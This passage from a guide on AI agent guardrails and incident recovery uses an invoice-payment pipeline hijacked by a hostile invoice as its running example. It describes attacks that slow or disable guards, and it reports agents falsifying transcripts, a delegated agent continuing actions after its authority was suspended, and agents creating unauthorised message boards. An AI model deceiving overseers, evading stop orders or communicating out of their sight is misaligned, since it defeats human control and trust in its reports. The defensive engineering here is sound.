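Rules give consistent verdicts, so they can repeat the same error every time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote rules for simulated airline customer service. Each rule checked a proposed booking change against the database before the change went through. The researchers compared every refusal with the task's reference solution and counted it as false if that solution made the refused change.

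| Rule | Refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that qualify | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 40 |
| Respect the limits on basic economy fares | 18 | 3 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Overall, 80% of refusals were correct, but the baggage rule was wrong 95% of the time and caused 40 of the 63 false refusals. A company that tracked only the overall figure might keep that rule for years.

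Even with the faulty baggage rule, a set of four rules raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain. Most of the gain came from the cancellation rule. But a correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

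In that study, people wrote the rules by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes rules based on a company's written policy, and ordinary code then checks whether the rules can work. For example, a shop's policy said to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so every conversation would have been stuck from the start. The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop because of structural faults.

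A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. One telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old runs.

1. They recorded runs in which the agent worked without any rules, and kept those in which it completed the task.
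2. They gave each recorded tool call to the rules, with only the information available at that point in the run.
3. For each combination of a rule and a tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused.
4. They flagged any combination that refused at least 90% of the calls.

The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. About half of the successful runs included such a request, so the rule would have blocked an essential step in many of them. The same condition applied to a tool for reconnecting a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction on reconnecting lines, so the repair removed it only from payment requests.

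Replay needs no further calls to a language model and no specially written tests, so it is easy to repeat whenever the policy changes. But it is only a screening test. Some refusals in successful runs are correct, because the agent may break a rule and still complete the task. The recording also continues unchanged after each refusal, whereas a live agent would try something else.

In the airline rules, one combination would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs (83%) and another 31 of 43 flight changes (72%), so neither reached the 90% line. Most of these refusals came from a rule that requires the customer to approve every change separately. The recorded agent had made several changes on a single "yes", but a live agent can ask again. The live agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the rules on and 39.2% without them, so the frequent refusals don't seem to have reduced overall success.

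Replay also can't test actions that are missing from the recordings. For example, one airline tool, which issues compensation certificates, never appeared in a successful run. In the invoice pipeline, the equivalent might be a refund to a foreign supplier, which happens twice a year and which someone would have to test by hand.

### Two sets of rules with the same mistake

Yu and colleagues checked the generated airline rules against a second set that people had written separately. The generated rules refused 228 calls in the recorded runs, and the hand-written rules refused all 228 as well. At least four of these refusals were wrong, even though both sets agreed on them. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allows cabin upgrades. Both sets of rules blocked upgrades too, because the airline uses the same tool for both changes.

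Agreement between guards is therefore weak evidence when both could have misread the policy in the same way. The researchers found the error by asking a language model to judge the refusals and then checking its objections against the booking records.

The language model also made many mistakes. In a separate test, it gave a second opinion on 159 calls and disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77. It was wrong about the facts in 30 of these, according to the records. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier were too old for a 24-hour cancellation period. The rules were wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved. The other 43 depended on how to read the policy, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. A company has to settle such questions before it can measure false alarms, because the answers determine which refusals count as false.

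In the same study, a set of rules both missed harmful payments and blocked a genuine one. In simulated banking tasks, the rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the rules and never with them. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had asked for, which the rules allowed because the user had paid the recipient before. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker, though the user still lost it. The rules also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

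A supplier register would have the same faults. As well as missing duplicate payments, it would block the first invoice from every new supplier.

### When the guard gives no verdict

A guard can also fail to give a verdict. It may crash, take too long, or have too many messages waiting. If the guard is a language model, it may also return text that the surrounding code can't read as a verdict, such as a paragraph of analysis without the required score.

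Model calls sometimes fail even in careful tests. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to re-score 624 finished conversations, the call failed for four of them, or 0.6%. If a guard failed at the same rate, about 6% of runs with ten checks would be missing at least one verdict.

The designer has to choose what happens when a guard gives no verdict. By default, the Guardrails library lets work continue, and the application receives the same true-or-false value as it would after a clean check. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe mode", a confusing name for a fail-open design. A different setting, "fail-secure mode", makes the library raise an exception instead.

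The documentation's example of a failure is an invalid model name. This is worse than a brief crash because the check fails on every message until someone corrects the name. A developer who mistypes it could run the pipeline for months with no working guard and no sign of a problem.

Reddy and colleagues also chose to fail open. If one of their rules crashes, the program records the error and allows the change, so a faulty rule doesn't block legitimate work. This is reasonable for short pieces of code that run on simulated bookings. The record also lets a developer find and fix the fault.

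The argument for failing open is strongest when failures are rare and random. Suppose each check in the earlier example gives no verdict 0.1% of the time. In 100,000 runs, failing closed would interrupt about 1,000 clean runs because of a missing verdict. Failing open would let through only about 0.1 more attacks, because the check that would have caught an attack is rarely the one that fails.

That changes if attackers can cause the failure. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that hostile content can severely slow guards that use a reasoning language model. If every attacked run in the example made the guard time out, failing open would let through all 90 attacks that the guard would otherwise have caught. A missing verdict would also become a warning sign, because about one in 11 runs without a verdict would be under attack, compared with one in 1,000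 overall.

### Choosing by the consequence

A pipeline doesn't need the same rule for every action. Refusing an unchecked action is the better choice on average if

q × L > (1 − q) × D,

where q is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and D is the cost of delaying a harmless one.

Suppose a bad payment costs £12,000 and delaying a good one costs £2. Even if only one payment in 1,000 is bad, the expected loss from continuing is £12, so the pipeline should refuse. A bad internal draft might waste £1 of someone's time, and a delay might cost 50p. Even if one draft in 11 is bad, the expected loss from continuing is about 9p, so the pipeline should continue.

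| Action with no verdict | If it goes ahead and is bad | If the pipeline refuses it and it is good | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | The money may be gone | The supplier waits | Refuse |
| Email a customer | Nobody can recall the email | The reply is late | Refuse |
| Write an internal draft | Someone deletes it | A colleague waits | Continue |
| Switch off an overheating machine | Production stops for a while | The machine may be ruined | Continue |

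The machine shows that refusing can also do irreversible harm. For most office pipelines, though, failing closed on payments, external emails and deletions and failing open on everything else gives most of the protection of failing closed everywhere, with a small part of the delay.

If the guard times out on the reader's output and the planner uses it anyway, the false account number can still get into the payment batch. The pipeline therefore needs to mark that output as unchecked, and the payment service should refuse any payment based on it until the check is complete. This requires a separate result for "no verdict", which the true-or-false field in OpenAI's default doesn't provide.

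The wording of a rule can also make it fail open or closed without anyone having chosen that behaviour. Yu and colleagues distinguish preconditions from prohibitions. A precondition such as "Pay only if the account is in the register" blocks the payment if the register is unavailable, whereas a prohibition such as "Refuse to pay an account on the fraud list" lets the payment through if the list is unavailable. For this reason, they prefer preconditions for approval and authorisation in their system.

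### When checks arrive faster than the guard can answer

Suppose a pipeline sends its guard 20 checks a minute. If each check takes two seconds, the guard is busy for 40 seconds of every minute. If each takes four seconds, the guard can complete only 15 checks a minute, so the backlog grows by five every minute.

After ten minutes, 50 checks are waiting, and a new one waits three minutes and 20 seconds before the guard starts on it. If the guard then returns to two seconds per check, it completes 30 a minute while 20 arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another five minutes.

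Delays become serious before the guard is completely full. If checks arrive at random times and each takes the same time, the average wait before a check starts is

ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where s is the time per check and ρ is the share of time that the guard is busy. At two seconds per check, the average wait is also two seconds. At 2.7 seconds, the guard is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is about 12 seconds. A slowdown of about a third has made the wait six times longer. In the invoice timeline, where the payment commits at eight seconds, a guard running alongside the agents would usually be too late.

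Slow guards have also disrupted published tests. In one task-allocation experiment by Hagag and colleagues, the monitor took so long that agents got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out, and the researchers excluded those results. In an airline test by Yu and colleagues, a guard that used a language model to check each change lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The rules used by Yu and colleagues took about three microseconds per decision.

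Because of that difference, using fixed rules for some checks is an easy way to reduce the load. For example, the pipeline can refuse a payment to an unregistered account immediately, without calling a language model. If fixed rules can settle half of the 20 checks, the language model has only ten left, which keep it busy 67% of the time even at four seconds each.

### Time limits and separate queues

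A time limit keeps one slow check from holding up all the others. It should cover waiting time as well as the check itself, because both count equally against a payment's deadline. When the limit runs out, the system should remove the check from the queue. Otherwise, the guard keeps working on checks that have already timed out, and almost every later check times out too. The overloaded guard in the example can still answer about 15 of every 20 checks if it drops those that can't finish in time.

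The designer still has to decide what happens to the other five. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hard limit on a guard's reasoning forces a choice between failing open, which lets unsafe actions through, and failing closed, which interrupts legitimate users. Automatic retries can make matters worse, because each one joins the same queue. For a payment, one retry after a short pause is reasonable, and after that the pipeline should hold the payment.

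A separate queue for important checks keeps payments from waiting behind status emails. Suppose five of the 20 checks each minute concern payments and each check takes four seconds. A guard reserved for payments would be busy only a third of the time. A second guard for the other 15 checks would be busy all the time, and any delay would put it behind. Two guards sharing one queue would each be busy 67% of the time, which uses the computers more efficiently. Separate queues are still worthwhile if payments must wait for a verdict and the other work can continue without one.

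Payments can still delay one another within their own queue. Limiting how many checks a single document or request can have waiting keeps one bad invoice from delaying payments to the other 39 suppliers.

The pipeline also needs to count missing verdicts and alert someone when they become more common, especially where it fails open. One missing verdict in 1,000 may be an ordinary network fault. If half the checks return no verdict, the model name may be wrong, the guard may be overloaded, or someone may be attacking the guard. The pipeline should then hold its payments until a person finds the cause.

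A developer can test all this before using the pipeline for real payments by replacing the guard with one that crashes, then one that never answers, then one that returns meaningless text. During the test, a dummy payment tool records every call. If it records a payment in any of the three cases, the pipeline fails open when it should fail closed.

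## Confirming the stop, undoing effects and restarting

By the time the guard has flagged the bad invoice and the payer has stopped, the false payment may already have gone out. The false account number may still be in the agents' shared memory, where the next run will read it, and another payment may be queued for when the payer restarts. If the connection broke before the bank's reply to a payment arrived, the payer may send that payment again when it restarts.

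Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that a business whose agent has started a payment has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Halting further changes to customer records doesn't correct the earlier ones.

### Checking that the work has ended

An agent's reported status can be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service.

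The agents' own records can be wrong too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the log of the system that received the action and treating the agent's account as a claim instead of evidence.

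In the invoice pipeline, someone would have to check five places:

| Where to check | Good evidence of a stop | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The payment service refuses a test payment that uses the payer's old credential | An admin page lists the credential as revoked |
| Queues | No payment, email or retry is waiting | The payer is idle |
| Child tasks | Every task that the planner or payer started has ended | The parent task has the status "cancelled" |
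| Schedulers | Nothing will restart the payer automatically | The payer's process has ended |
| The bank | Its record contains no payments after the stop | The payer reports that it sent none |

The test payment should be for a penny, to another of the company's own accounts, in case the service accepts it.

Retries make it hard to know how long to keep watching. Many programs retry a failed call after a pause that doubles each time. If the first pause lasts b and the program makes n retries, the last retry starts about

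b(2ⁿ − 1)

after the first failure. With a first pause of one minute and five retries, that is 31 minutes. If the bank's record is clean after ten minutes, a payment could still go out later. The company can wait the full 31 minutes, or find the retry queue and hold everything in it.

Isolating one machine may not be enough either, because an agent can act through several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. The workshop report lists revoking credentials among the areas that need more attention.

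### Stand-down drills

Unless a company rehearses these checks, it may discover only during a real incident that its stop doesn't work. On 20 September 2026, an automatic stop at OpenAI failed to fire, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to all systems and is no longer doing anything. The article says that an organisation should give its agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey such an order. The drill must also include teams of agents, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together.

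Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests a procedure for broadband companies:

1. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes. These include a notification to a vendor and an account update that waits in a queue.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs captured what happened.

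A team drill for the invoice pipeline would run all four agents with a dummy bank. The stop order should come at a busy moment, such as when the planner is handing a batch to the payer. The company could then measure:

- the time from the order to the last payment in the dummy bank's record
- the number of payments and emails after the order
- the number of child tasks still running and jobs still in a queue
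- whether any agent took over another's work
- whether the notifier kept working, if the company wanted to spare it.

Testing the payer alone can't reveal a takeover, because the payer might stop perfectly in the test even if the planner in the full pipeline would pass the batch to a second payer.

One successful drill is weak evidence because the result can depend on when the stop order arrives. Even 30 successful drills at random moments are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The company should time some drills for the most difficult moments, such as just before a payment commits.

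### Undoing effects by compensation

A later action can sometimes reverse an effect. Database researchers call this compensation. They developed it for long transactions, which they split into short steps, each with an operation that undoes it. For example, cancelling a flight booking compensates for making it.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the idea to agents. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so the customer has paid for a trip that can't go ahead. A developer could ask the agent's model to clean up, but the researchers consider this unreliable. As failures and retries accumulate, the model has more to keep track of and is more likely to make a mistake. RAC instead uses ordinary code to manage the recovery:

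1. RAC records every tool call in a permanent log before it runs, then adds the result and whether the call succeeded.
2. If a call fails and the fault seems temporary, RAC retries it. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative call.
3. If the alternative also fails, RAC uses the log to work out the order of the completed actions. It then undoes them in reverse, so that it reverses each action before the ones it depended on.
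4. For each action, it looks up the compensating tool and takes the inputs from the log. To cancel a flight, for instance, it needs the confirmation reference from the booking.
5. It gives the agent a summary of what it has undone. If a compensation fails, it logs the error and sends it to the user.

A tool's developer can name its compensating tool in the tool's definition, or the pipeline's developer can supply the pair. If neither has done so, RAC prompts a language model to find a compensating tool.

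The researchers tested RAC on two sets of tasks, τ²-bench and REALM-Bench, with added faults. They included some tasks that no agent could complete, since a good recovery system also has to clean up after a failure. On complex problems, they report that RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both time and tokens than recovery methods based on language models. One reason is that a system that plans the whole task in advance can get stuck replanning when something unexpected happens. Three of the four researchers work for the software company WSO2 and were testing their own design. The reported figures measure time and tokens, so they don't show how often RAC undid everything it should have.

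RAC deals with faults, so a company would have to adapt it for attacks. After a guard's flag, RAC should skip the retry and the alternative call, because both would give a hijacked agent more attempts. It should also undo only the tainted actions, which a provenance record could identify. The published procedure goes through every completed action in the log, so it would try to recall the legitimate payments along with the false one.

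More dangerously, RAC treats any action without a compensating tool as having had no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If nobody had paired the payment tool with a recall tool, RAC would skip the false payment and could still report a successful rollback. For any tool that can change something outside the pipeline, it is safer to assume that the effect remains, and the program should alert a person.

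Some effects can't be undone. A payment recall is only a request, and the recipient may already have moved the money. A second email can correct the first, but only after the supplier has read the mistake. In the smart home, another command can switch the lamp back, but nobody can take back a wrong answer that a user has acted on. The recovery log should therefore distinguish effects that the company has reversed from those it has only corrected or can't change.

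### Going back to a checkpoint

The company could instead restore a saved state of the pipeline, called a checkpoint, and rerun it from there. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, this prevented every harmful effect in LangGraph after the alert, but agents had to redo most of the healthy work.

Restoring a checkpoint changes the pipeline's state but not the bank's. Suppose the payer has sent 15 legitimate payments since the checkpoint. The restored pipeline has no record of them, so it sends all 15 again.

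The checkpoint also has to predate the contamination, which can happen long before the flag. In the invoice timeline, a checkpoint taken at 4 seconds predates the flag, but the planner's batch already contains the false number. The company needs a checkpoint from before the reader opened the bad invoice, and it has to remove that invoice before the rerun, or the reader will open it again.

### One identifier for each payment

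A unique identifier can prevent duplicate payments. The payer includes it in the request, and the payment service stores it with the result. If another request has the same identifier, the service returns the stored result instead of making a second payment. If the connection breaks and the payer doesn't know whether the first request arrived, the payer can safely retry. SoundGate's effect keys serve the same purpose.

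What goes into the identifier determines which duplicates the service can catch:

| Identifier based on | Retry in the same run | Same payment in a new run | Same invoice in a new run, different account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number for each request | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays twice |
| Run and invoice number | Pays once | Pays twice | Pays twice |
| All payment details | Pays once | Pays once | Pays twice |
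| Supplier and invoice number | Pays once | Pays once | Pays once |

The supplier and invoice number therefore give the best protection against duplicates. They also block a second payment that the company does owe, for example because the first went to the false account. Blocking it is still a sensible default, since a person should authorise paying the same invoice twice.

The finance manager's approval still has to cover the account number, so a payment needs one identifier for detecting duplicates and a separate fingerprint of all its details for approval.

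Ordinary code should create both from the payment's structured fields. If a language model writes part of the identifier, such as a description of the payment, the wording may change in a rerun, and the service would then treat the duplicate as a new payment.

### Cleaning the shared memory

Before restarting, the company also has to remove the false account number from everything that agents will read, including shared memory, conversation histories, saved runs, drafts and search indexes. The planner may have copied the number into the supplier register, so the company should compare the register with a copy that no agent could change.

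Airlock's records identify each version of a shared item by a fingerprint of its contents, so an operator can find the last version from before the contamination, restore it, and re-enter the honest changes made since. The fingerprint can also reveal exact copies. It won't match a reworded note such as "Northwind has moved to a new bank", but the provenance record can still show that the note's author had read the bad invoice.

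Airlock's full quarantine permanently holds tainted outputs and pending effects, so operators have to replace them with new ones made from clean material. This takes more work than releasing the held ones, but nobody has to judge whether a tainted payment batch is safe.

### Correcting an agent partway through a task

It would be quicker to tell the planner that the account number was false and let it continue. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents handle new information partway through a task, using 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including an online shop and a discussion forum. Each agent began with an incomplete or mistaken request. At 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The agent kept its history, and its earlier changes to the website remained.

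Agents completed the following share of tasks when the user added a requirement. The researchers judged the comparison runs by the final request, even though those runs never received the update.

| Model | Without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
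| Mistral-Large-3 | 8% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the update, and further actions added little. After corrections of a mistake, which are closest to the case of the false account number, Claude Opus 4.5 completed a little over half the tasks.

The agents clearly used the updates, but even the best model often failed. Some of those failures must come from the difficulty of the tasks, since agents fail many web tasks without any interruption. The models are also older, and the users were changing a request instead of stopping an attack. The study therefore can't show how often a planner would keep using a false account number after a correction. For payments, though, starting a new run that has never contained the number is safer than relying on the planner to ignore it.

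### A restart that came too early

A problem can recur if an organisation restarts before understanding it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took the shared software repository offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July newly started agents had created another message board. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message.

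OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the first response cleared the old message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the repository. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They repaired the faults they knew about and restarted the evaluations.

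Wiping the repository also couldn't change the model. The agents that built the new board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. An ordinary invoice pipeline usually doesn't retrain its model between runs, but its shared memory can similarly carry bad material into the next run.

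Before a restart, someone should therefore be able to explain what went wrong and what has changed since. Guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October 2026 adds practical checks. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. They should also preserve what investigators need, and resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should map and restrict the ways code could relaunch itself.

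The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so the invoice attack wouldn't count as one. The restart checks are still useful for a payment pipeline.

### Recovering the invoice pipeline

Suppose the stop came too late. The payer has sent the false payment and 15 of the 39 honest ones, so 24 suppliers are still waiting. The company could recover in this order:

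1. **Call the bank.** The finance manager asks the bank to recall the false payment immediately, before the recipient can move the money.
2. **Confirm the stop.** The pipeline's technical owner checks the permissions, queues, child tasks, schedulers and bank record, and holds anything that is still waiting.
3. **Keep the evidence.** The technical owner copies the invoice, the logs and the shared memory to storage that no agent can change.
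4. **Match the payments.** The bank's record should contain 16 payments from the batch. If the outcome of any payment is unclear, the company treats it as sent until the bank replies.
5. **Clean up.** The technical owner restores the memory and the register to versions from before the reader opened the invoice, and deletes the batch and the saved run from the working system.
6. **Fix the cause.** The payment service now refuses any account number that doesn't match the register.
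7. **Test the repair.** The company runs the pipeline with the bad invoice and a dummy bank. The service has to refuse the false account, and a stop order during the test has to work.
8. **Start a new run.** The new run contains only the 24 unpaid invoices. The payment service still has the identifiers of the 15 honest payments, so it will refuse to repeat them if one of those invoices gets in by mistake.

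Different people should decide what leaves quarantine:

| Material | Who may release it |
|---|---|
| The old payment batch | Nobody, because the planner makes a new one |
| The shared memory and the register | The technical owner, from a clean version |
| The 24 unpaid invoices | Finance staff, after comparing them with the register |
| The suspect invoice | The finance manager, after phoning the supplier on a number that the company had before the invoice arrived |
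| The payer's permission to make payments | The finance manager and the technical owner together |

No agent, including the guard, should be able to release any of this. A language-model guard would have to reread the hidden instruction to review the invoice. If the supplier confirms the debt is genuine, the finance manager can pay it by hand to the registered account, so the original file never has to go back into the pipeline.
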